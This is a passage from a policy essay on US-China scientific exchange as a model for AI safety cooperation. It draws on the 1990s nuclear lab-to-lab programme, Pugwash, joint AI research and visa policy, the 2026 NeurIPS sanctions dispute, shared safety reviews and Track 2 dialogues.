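The formal programme dates from July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Energy Department to set it up. Yang had advised Hecker to come either as a scientist dealing with the Chinese laboratory or as an official dealing with the defence commission above it, with "no mixing", but the Americans mixed the two roles. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes an oversight group from six parts of the US government that checked whether the scientists' contacts fitted American policy. Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia National Laboratories when she wrote it.

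They limited the exchange to protecting nuclear material, verifying arms agreements and controlling nuclear exports, with some work on energy and the environment. Unlike the programme with Russia, it involved no payments to the other side, and each country contributed its own staff and equipment. Hecker had wanted to begin with basic science and work up to warhead safety. He thinks that, because of the tight supervision, the Americans lost the close ties they had built with China's weapons designers.

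Still, the workshops reached people whom diplomats did not. In August 1997, 18 scientists travelled 28 hours from the weapons academy in Mianyang to Beijing to hear how American laboratories help control nuclear exports. The US embassy called it the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry. Other proposals failed. For example, the Americans suggested jointly studying tremors from mining to help tell them apart from nuclear tests, but the institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might reveal the size of past explosions.

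The main project was a demonstration near Beijing in mid-1998 of how to protect a vault of real nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The two sides were discussing work at a real nuclear site as the next step.

### The Cox report

In June 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. In October it widened the inquiry to spying at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese walk-in agent had given the CIA a document with details of the W-88, an American warhead for submarine missiles.

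The committee's public report of May 1999 accused China of stealing design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua 1999) quotes the report's passage on the exchange. The committee argued that visits let Chinese scientists meet American weapons designers outside official sessions, which made the designers easier to target. It also complained, fairly, that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of such visits against the benefits.

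In April 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of central intelligence, concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also wanted a separate assessment of contacts between the laboratories, and noted that such contacts could be valuable for nuclear safety.

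The case against the visits was much weaker. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the committee presented no evidence that any visit had lost a secret. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, found factual errors in the committee's report, including a missile range that mixed up miles and kilometres. Some of these critics had an interest in the matter, because Di Capua worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the accused laboratories, and the editor of the Stanford volume had once directed it. But the agent delivered the W-88 document in 1995, before the joint workshops began in 1996, so the workshops cannot have been its source.

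By then Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had become the public face of the scandal. The government dismissed him and held him in solitary confinement for copying restricted files, but never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. American officials discouraged contact with the Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government ended it.

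### What the collapse cost

Hecker met Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, in 2004 to discuss resuming cooperation. The Chinese wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would accept "legal", but after the Cox report they would not write "beneficial". The wording mattered to the Chinese scientists because many people in China, including some of their relatives, had come to believe that the scientists had merely copied American bombs.

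Work on civilian sites did recover. Before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material, and in 2016 China opened a nuclear security training centre that it had developed with American help. It is uncertain whether any of this work benefited China's weapons sites. Hecker writes in one place that he does not know how much did, and in another that he believes security improved everywhere.

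The clearest loss when the exchange ended was the rare view it had given Americans of China's weapons laboratories. The exchange had also opened early discussions on warhead safety and on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. China meanwhile continued a similar exchange with Russia's weapons laboratories, which was still going in 2020.

It is harder to argue that the exchange would have restrained China. In October 1994, the weapons academy conducted a nuclear test during a visit by Hecker's delegation and did not tell its guests. China's arsenal has since grown from a few hundred warheads to perhaps 600, and friendly relations between scientists would probably not have prevented that.

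### The scientists' route through Pugwash

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War also met outside laboratory programmes, at the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The talks were private and the scientists attended as individuals, which made the conferences an early form of Track 2 dialogue. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its co-founder Joseph Rotblat.

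Missile defence is the usual example of the Pugwash conferences' influence. From 1961 to 1975, a smaller Soviet-American group met after the conferences. Slides by the physicist Frank von Hippel, published by Pugwash (2025), give the participants' account. In it, the Americans convinced their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would be counterproductive, and the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders. The usual reasoning was that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences.

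But von Hippel also describes a cause that had little to do with Pugwash. The US Army had planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities, residents objected, and Congress turned against the system. President Nixon then traded it for limits on the Soviet system. Both explanations can be true, since the first is about why Soviet leaders wanted a treaty and the second is about why Nixon had to settle for one.

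Scientific exchanges had more mixed results on the test ban. In 1962 scientists at Pugwash discussed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground tests, and that December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three. The governments still could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

Historians take the influence seriously. *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of political scientist Matthew Evangelista's 1999 book of the same name, calls his case for it powerful. The overview *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* cites a literature review that found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both treaties. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, cautions that it is hard to trace what anyone learned at the meetings because they were private.

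Mikhail Millionshchikov, the Soviet co-chairman of the smaller group, claimed more in a 1972 memorandum quoted in slides from the physics institute ICTP. He credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and against biological weapons. He was reporting to his own academy on 15 years of the movement's work, so he had reason to give it generous credit.

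### Which conditions AI companies could meet

The laboratory programmes did best when officials approved the aims and left the details to scientists. An AI exchange could work the same way, with Bessent and He Lifeng approving a short list of subjects and security engineers from the companies arranging the rest. But governments can withdraw permission for reasons unrelated to the work, as the US and China did in 1999 and the US and Russia did in 2014.

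The subject of cooperation also has to be narrow and useful to both sides. Locks and alarms protected both countries from thieves without improving anyone's weapons. The nearest equivalent in AI is protecting a model's parameters from theft, which matters to OpenAI and Anthropic but much less to Chinese developers that publish theirs. Warnings about stray AI agents suit both groups better and, unlike tests for dangerous abilities, do little to improve anyone's models.

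Each side must also be able to say what it gained. In a round table published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), a participant in the Russian programme recalled warning an American official that there would be suspicion if only one side benefited. Russia's institutes badly needed money, but large AI companies do not need each other's money, so the benefit would have to be information. The quarrel over the word "beneficial" suggests that, while the work is going well, the two governments should publish a list of what each has gained.

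An AI company could give assurances like the Russian ones by running an agreed test on its own model and sending a signed record of the result. But a computer log is easier to fake than a photograph of a new alarm. Even an honest result might show a rival how strong an unreleased model is, and the Chinese institute refused to share data on mining tremors for much the same reason.

The largest difference is ownership. Governments owned the nuclear laboratories, which had no customers to lose, while an AI company that admits a failure may lose business to a domestic competitor. Its chief executive also cannot make promises for the rest of the industry. But a company can act without waiting for a six-agency committee, at least until its government objects.

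The American and Russian laboratories had also largely finished their arms race, since both countries had stopped testing and were shrinking their arsenals. China had carried out about 45 tests to America's 1,054 and was hurrying to complete a few more before a ban. The exchange with China is therefore the better comparison for AI, where the race is still under way. That exchange achieved less than the Russian one and lasted only about four years. But the two countries are months apart in AI rather than decades, so American engineers would have more to learn from their Chinese colleagues than Hecker's scientists did. They could also begin with methods both sides have already published, which would give a future inquiry like the Cox committee's less reason to allege theft.

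## Joint research, student exchange and shared scientific reviews

Universities publish most of their research, so American and Chinese academics can work together on AI without giving the other country much that isn't public anyway. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those in any other pair of countries, and Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* gives a figure of about 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021. Both governments have since made such collaboration harder, though neither has banned it.

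### Counting joint papers

A paper counts as joint if it has at least one author at an American institution and one at a Chinese institution, whatever their nationalities. A paper by a Chinese student and an American professor, both at Stanford, counts as American, but adding the student's former supervisor in Beijing as an author would make it joint.

Counts of joint papers differ even for the same two years. Feng, reporting on Stanford's AI Index, described a fall from more than 10,000 in 2020, while ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, found a rise of about 3%. Databases keep adding papers long after a year ends, so early counts tend to understate the latest year, which may explain part of the difference.

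The trend also depends on what analysts compare the joint papers with. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| American AI papers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chinese AI papers | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Joint papers | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 10% | 12% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 3% |
| Joint papers divided by the geometric mean of both totals | 0.10 | 0.06 |

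In this example, cooperation grows by a fifth, becomes more important to Americans and much less important to the Chinese, and falls by 40% on the last measure. The real data look similar because China's output has grown fast. Its share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers from selected conferences and journals up to 2021. In that sample, a growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had slipped since 2017.

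The last row of the table is close to the measure in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by ASPI, an Australian think tank that receives money from Australia's defence department. ASPI also gives a paper less weight if authors from other countries took part. It counted more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, of which AI is only a part. Joint US-China work peaked in 2019 and, by the adjusted measure, is drifting back to its 2005 level. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by the end of the data.

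Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analyzed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they calculated how many joint papers two countries would write if every country kept its total number of collaborations and partners but chose the partners at random. The number of joint US-China papers rose, but from 2000 onward it fell further and further below this prediction. This began long before the two governments started to restrict research, so politics cannot be the only cause. To match the prediction, American researchers would have had to move a large part of their foreign cooperation to China.

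More recent data suggest that politics later affected collaboration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications up to 2025 and found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, followed by a period of "strategic bifurcation". The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) gives 2019 as the peak year for US-China partnership in that research.

The latest count covers only NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences. Knight found in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* that 141 of the papers accepted in 2025 were collaborations between American and Chinese organisations, up from 134 of 4,497 the year before, though the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Knight used OpenAI's coding tool Codex for the analysis, so the exact figures may contain some errors, but cooperation at the conference has clearly not collapsed. American and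 Chinese researchers also build on each other's work without writing together. For example, 106 of the Chinese papers used Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

Only a small part of the joint work concerns safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign source of co-authors on American AI safety papers and stayed ahead. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Georgetown researchers estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research concerned safety, broadly defined to include bias and reliability. If the same share applied to joint papers, there were about 190 joint safety papers in 2021, and far fewer about keeping control of very capable systems.

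### How researchers move and meet

Joint papers often result from researchers moving between the two countries. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* draws on data about more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers. Most AI scientists who move to either country come from the other, and they keep working with colleagues in the country they left. Refusing a doctoral student a visa may therefore also prevent papers that the student would have written with former classmates ten years later.

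Leading Chinese AI researchers who work in the United States usually stay. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the country in 2025 (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). The fall in new arrivals is a bigger problem for the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there from all countries had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. The number of Chinese students in the United States, in all subjects, fell from about 372,000 in the 2019–20 academic year to about 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education.

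A visiting Chinese doctoral student or professor typically spends a year in an American laboratory, often with money from the state's China Scholarship Council, and returns home with new contacts. Larger arrangements have suffered more. Georgia Tech and the University of Michigan both ended partnerships with Chinese universities after pressure from Congress. Small programmes continue, such as one on AI that brought Yale students together with students from Renmin University in Beijing in March 2026, according to ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026).

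Companies have hosted similar exchanges in their own laboratories. Microsoft opened a research centre in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a widely adopted design that made much larger neural networks practical to train. The centre also trained many people who later worked for Chinese competitors. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found 01.AI.

People from all these places meet at conferences. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, according to KrASIA, and ByteDance had a recruiting booth there. Papers rarely mention methods that were tried and abandoned, but a scientist can learn about a competitor's abandoned methods in a conversation at a poster.

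### The China Initiative and what it did to scientists

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. According to ASPI, it turned mainly to prosecuting academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties on federal grant applications. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage and that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

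Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities during the programme's last months. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

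Two other studies measured scientists' work instead of their feelings. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the programme began wrote lower-quality papers on average afterwards and worked less with American co-authors. Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, those with collaborators in China became less productive than the others. Neither study is about AI, and AI researchers depend less on federal money than life scientists do because companies also fund and hire them.

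Researchers' fear has persisted since the China Initiative ended. Mengye Ren of New York University told The Wire China that people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Some members of Congress want to revive the initiative.

### Visas, lists and bills

A 2020 presidential order, which Biden kept in force, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's use of civilian technology for its military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further, announcing that the US would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Within weeks, Trump made their admission part of a trade truce, and in August he spoke of letting in 600,000, more than twice the number then in the country. US policy on Chinese students therefore depends on trade negotiations, much as the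 AI talks do.

Other changes apply to every nationality. In August 2025 the administration proposed limiting student stays to four years at a time, shorter than most American doctorates. In September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new applications for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled workers from abroad. Since February 2026 the government has favoured better-paid applicants for these visas. This helps AI companies, which pay well, and hurts new graduates who want to join a small company.

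The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions it associates with problematic activities such as unauthorised technology transfer, and consults it when funding university research. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that the July 2026 version named 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, and that Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University were among the new names. China's Commerce Ministry accused the US of politicising science. Neither university is a defence academy, and several of the Chinese scholars who have suggested ways to prevent AI crises between the two countries work at Fudan. American academics can still write to these scholars, but those who want Pentagon funding have a reason to avoid contact.

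Even when a partner is not on a restricted list, an American academic has to do many checks. Bucknall and colleagues say these usually include asking whether anyone could misuse the results, looking into the partner's military links, and comparing names with sanctions lists and research subjects with export rules. A large university has staff for this work, but a doctoral student planning a small joint paper may choose a different partner to avoid it.

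Some politicians want to go further. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with listed Chinese institutions. The House included it in its version of the annual defence bill in September 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final text that December. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley would have forbidden Americans to help advance AI in China, and it has not become law either. Bills like these can still discourage collaboration, because a scientist starting a five-year project has to guess what the rules will be when it ends, and the SAFE Research Act would have counted past collaborations.

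### An agreement that leaves AI out

The US-China Science and Technology Agreement of 1979 was one of the first agreements between the two governments after they established diplomatic relations. It sets the terms on which their agencies work together. The governments renewed it roughly every five years until August 2023, when the Biden administration began using short extensions while it negotiated stricter terms.

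The two governments signed the new version of their science and technology agreement on 13 December 2024. It runs for five years from 27 August 2024 and covers subjects such as climate, oceans, geology, influenza and air quality, but excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI (Lan, 2024, *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*). It covers only basic research and includes new rules on researchers' safety and on sharing data equally (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). The governments announced the agreement without having published its text. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that Biden was limiting the next president's options, but Trump has not ended the agreement.

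Because of the exclusion, the two governments need another legal basis if they want their agencies to study AI safety together. They could amend the agreement to allow work on AI safety only, or write a legal basis into the AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026. The exclusion does not forbid a professor at Berkeley from writing a safety paper with one at Tsinghua.

### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

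On 23 March 2026 the American foundation that runs NeurIPS published rules for that year's conference, barring papers from organisations under US sanctions. It linked to a government search tool to check who was affected, but the tool also covers companies that face much lighter restrictions, such as limits on American investment. Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, appeared to lose the right to submit papers.

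Chinese scientific societies reacted within two days. On 25 March, the China Computer Federation called on its members to stop submitting and reviewing papers for NeurIPS and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026). Two more societies joined it the next day. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped funding trips to the conference and said it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers when evaluating researchers.

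The organisers backed down the same day. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, saying it had never meant to go beyond what the law requires. The corrected rule excludes only people and organisations on the list of "Specially Designated Nationals". Americans may not do business with them, and the law treats reviewing and publishing a paper as a service. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* invites everyone else to submit, as was the conference's earlier practice.

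CAST did not change its position after the apology, according to The Wire China. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Chinese officials also asked the organisers of domestic conferences how their events could compete better.

Official disapproval may deter Chinese researchers less than it seems. The China Computer Federation had also lowered its rating of IJCAI, another international AI conference, in the months before the 2026 meeting. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* ("A review of IJCAI 2026"). Many of them could not attend because the German consulate in Guangzhou refused their visas. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings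 in Atlanta and Paris, and its list of accepted papers will give better evidence of the boycott's effect.

The NeurIPS dispute arose from a wrong link and a foundation's caution. No American official had asked for the exclusion. Lawyers tend to read sanctions rules broadly when violations carry severe penalties and nobody rewards their organisation for openness. A clear government statement of what the rules allow would help conferences and universities more than a general declaration in favour of exchange.

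### Chinese limits on data and travel

China restricts the channel too, often without publishing a rule. Academics at public universities generally need permission for official trips abroad, and the public learned of the early 2025 warning against travel to the United States only through news reports. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) also reported that the authorities had barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they reviewed its sale to Meta. That case concerned an investment, but scientists with valuable ideas could conclude from it that they might be barred from leaving too.

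Chinese data laws affect joint research because the approval rule for important data covers hospitals and universities as well as companies, and large sets of personal data require a review or a standard contract. Researchers in both countries can work around this by running the same code on their own data and exchanging only the results. In 2023 China's main database of academic papers cut off foreign users from parts of its collection, including many theses, which made it harder for them to follow Chinese work not published in English.

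### Reviewing the evidence together

In a shared scientific review, experts read published research, state what the evidence supports, and explain where they disagree. They can do this without a joint laboratory or visiting students. Governments can then debate policy from a shared account of the facts.

The International AI Safety Report is the most important shared scientific review. Governments agreed to produce it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of its advisory panel. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who later co-led the World Internet Conference's reports. The United States nominated Saif Khan, an official who had worked on semiconductor policy. Two of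 the report's senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, came from Tsinghua University.

The panel members could comment on drafts, but the independent writers decided the content. Governments have more power over the climate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. The AI report's procedure is faster and makes it harder for a government to delete an unwelcome sentence, but it also leaves governments freer to ignore the result.

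The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement by describing it. Its first edition recorded that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of advanced AI, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest chance but deserved attention because the damage could be so severe. Readers in both Beijing and Washington could find their own view there. The report also makes no policy recommendations, which avoids the question of whether they would benefit China or the United States.

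More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. The US government declined to back it this time, *Time* magazine reported, though American researchers still took part. The report could go ahead without US backing because no single government controls it. But an American official who wants to use it in talks with China has to cite a document that the administration did not support.

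The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, covers what scientists should study next. It came out of a meeting in Singapore that April of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, many of whom were in the city for a large machine-learning conference. Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The planning committee included Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua and three professors from American universities, Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

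The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts research into three groups: building AI systems that people can trust, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It avoids the more contentious disputes by focusing on topics with broad support and leaving out most policy questions. It also notes that rivals can gain from sharing some safety work, just as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents.

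A list of research priorities such as the Singapore Consensus is easier to agree on than a programme of work because it needs no funding. The two governments have not announced joint funding for any of its topics. The International AI Safety Report is limited by its reliance mostly on published evidence, which covers a company's strongest models only when the company chooses to describe them.

### The case against exchange, and the reply

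Critics of exchange can accept that published papers are harmless, because they worry mainly about unpublished knowledge. A researcher who has spent years in a leading laboratory knows which experiments failed, how to find faults in a training run and whom to ask for help. Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and the government encourages civilian scientists to help the military. So a Chinese professor may be unable to refuse if the army asks for help, and an American colleague may never find out.

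Critics also argue that China gains more from these exchanges than the United States does. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese students attend American universities, while only about a thousand Americans study in China. If the gap between the two countries' best models is only a few months, a small amount of help could close it. Trump made a blunt version of this argument in September 2026, CBS News reported: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* lists fear of theft and espionage among the main reasons for the decline in cooperation.

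Both critics and supporters of student exchange can cite the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. During the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s, the US government accused him of communist sympathies, held him under partial house arrest for five years and sent him to China in 1955, where he led the country's missile programme. Critics can point out how much his American education helped a rival's military. Supporters answer that he had wanted to stay and that American officials drove him out.

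Supporters of student exchange have better evidence for AI than a single case. Most of the leading Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in the United States and strengthened American laboratories. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. Closing American universities to Chinese students would not have prevented DeepSeek, and it would have deprived American companies of many of their best researchers.

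Universities also have fewer secrets to lose than they once did. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. Companies now hold the knowledge that critics worry about most, and they already control who enters their laboratories and can screen their staff. This concentration in companies also limits how much academics can help, because they cannot test the strongest models without a company's permission.

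*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* may be correct, but it is a weaker argument for exchange because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, and their papers might have had as much impact without the cooperation. The studies of the China Initiative are more convincing because they followed the same kinds of scientists before and after a sudden change in policy.

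The objection justifies narrow limits, such as keeping researchers from military universities out of laboratories that design advanced chips. It is a poor reason to restrict open work on AI safety, because both sides intend to publish the results and the work does not threaten the critics' goal of staying ahead. The Pentagon's list is too broad because it names whole universities, with thousands of scientists who have nothing to do with weapons. A list of sensitive laboratories and subjects would protect more and do less damage, although officials would have to update it often.

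### Who gains, who pays, who can stop it and what it can deliver

American universities and companies gain talented students and staff, and Chinese researchers gain training, contacts and recognition. Safety researchers everywhere benefit from methods that someone else has checked. Both governments gain people who understand the other country's AI research, whom they will need if their official talks ever become technical.

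Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States have suffered the most, through investigations, ruined careers and fear. Universities pay for lawyers and compliance staff. Chinese researchers who submit to certain conferences may lose credit at home. The United States also runs a real risk, even if nobody can measure it, that some of what it teaches will reach the Chinese military.

Either government can reduce the exchange with visa rules, funding rules or travel bans, and smaller organisations can interrupt it by being too careful, as NeurIPS did for four days. Nobody can stop it completely while researchers in both countries publish openly. Shared reviews are the hardest part to block, because they need only a few dozen willing experts and can continue if one government withdraws its support.

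Within a year, academics could publish another joint assessment of the evidence, run the same safety tests in both countries and compare the results. Academics cannot commit a government to anything or warn it of an accident in time. With little effort, the two governments could help by publishing a short list of safety subjects on which their scientists may work together without special permission. This would reassure researchers who are nervous about collaborating more than praise for cooperation from either president would.

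## Unofficial dialogues and civil society

At Track 2 dialogues, American and Chinese experts discuss subjects more sensitive than those they cover in joint papers and scientific reviews, such as AI in weapons. The talks are private, and governments can disown anything the participants suggest. Several American organisations run these dialogues with Chinese partners, and the best-documented series on AI began in 2019.

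### How a dialogue runs

In July 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. Afterwards, staff from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Participants described how the talks began at a public event, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). By June 2026 the two teams had met 14 times, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

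Private foundations pay for the meetings. The main funder is the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, and Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* also credits the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles. The teams meet in neutral countries and have met several times in Munich. During the pandemic they met online.

Each host chooses its own team. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, has led the American side, which has included the war-gaming specialist Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. CISS draws on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, who also meet among themselves between rounds. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that nearly 40 people attended the February 2025 round.

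The participants agreed at the start to keep the talks private, and they published nothing about them for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, said the privacy reduced the pressure. He also valued the dinners, because people who had eaten together found it easier to continue by video when the pandemic came.

Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged short memos, and Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American officers believe Chinese engineers do not know how unreliable AI is, they may expect China to deploy unsafe weapons and feel they have to rush too. A Chinese memo that lists the same failures as the American one gives them less reason to rush.

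The teams also play through invented crises. Schneider began with simple written scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and was surprised that the group could discuss nuclear weapons at the first attempt. When the group later met in person, Chinese and American players joined the same team to work out how to stop a mistake by an AI system from escalating. The two sides take turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider learned a lot from the differences between the dangers each side chose.

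The dialogue's participants also spent years on a glossary, since they kept using the same words for different things. At the ninth round, in February 2024, they compared their governments' published definitions of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", without trying to agree on a single definition for each. A year later they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The work is slow, but the five official nuclear powers needed ten years for their own glossary of nuclear terms.

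The Chinese participants doubted more than the Americans that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work, would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting of CISS attributed this partly to a Chinese philosophical tradition that treats knowledge as gained through experience and never complete. Dong's other explanation, that many Chinese companies concentrate on practical products, is more convincing, though DeepSeek's founder has made general intelligence his company's goal.

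Ideas from unofficial dialogues reach officials in several ways. Participants publish essays, such as those by Sisson and other members of both delegations in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Some return to government, and others brief former colleagues. R. David Edelman, a former White House official on the American team, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study of each question. They can take an idea from a Track 2 meeting and deny any connection with it.

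### Other series

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which helped to host the Chinese table tennis team's tour of the United States in 1972, runs a yearly dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Unlike the Brookings talks, each round produces a written agreement, which the hosts send to agencies in both governments. In October 2025 eight Americans led by Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, met a larger Chinese delegation in Beijing. Their proposals on AI, in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), included these:

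- Neither country should carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- The governments should open talks on AI safety that aim for test methods whose results both sides can use, instead of uniform standards.
- Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on losing control of AI, protected from pressure by either government.

The delegates also noted a translation problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who agrees to discuss AI *anquan* may be thinking of censorship or state stability, while an American may be thinking of biological weapons.

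None of the eight Americans worked for a developer of frontier models, which makes the proposal for talks among laboratories less persuasive. The document also recommends that both governments narrow their export controls, which gives American officials who disagree a reason to ignore the rest.

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington takes part in a dialogue on economics that includes AI. He and Wang Jisi of Peking University exchanged visits in 2022, when few scholars were travelling, and their institutions then held two conferences with a dozen scholars from both countries, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange*. Kennedy told NPR, in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, that such talks give each side a road map of how the other might react.

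Some dialogue series get much less attention. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that another group of experts with close government ties was holding a round of its own talks in Thailand while official delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that AI was also on the agenda of an August 2026 Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing between Chinese agencies and Americans from the Asia Society and elsewhere.

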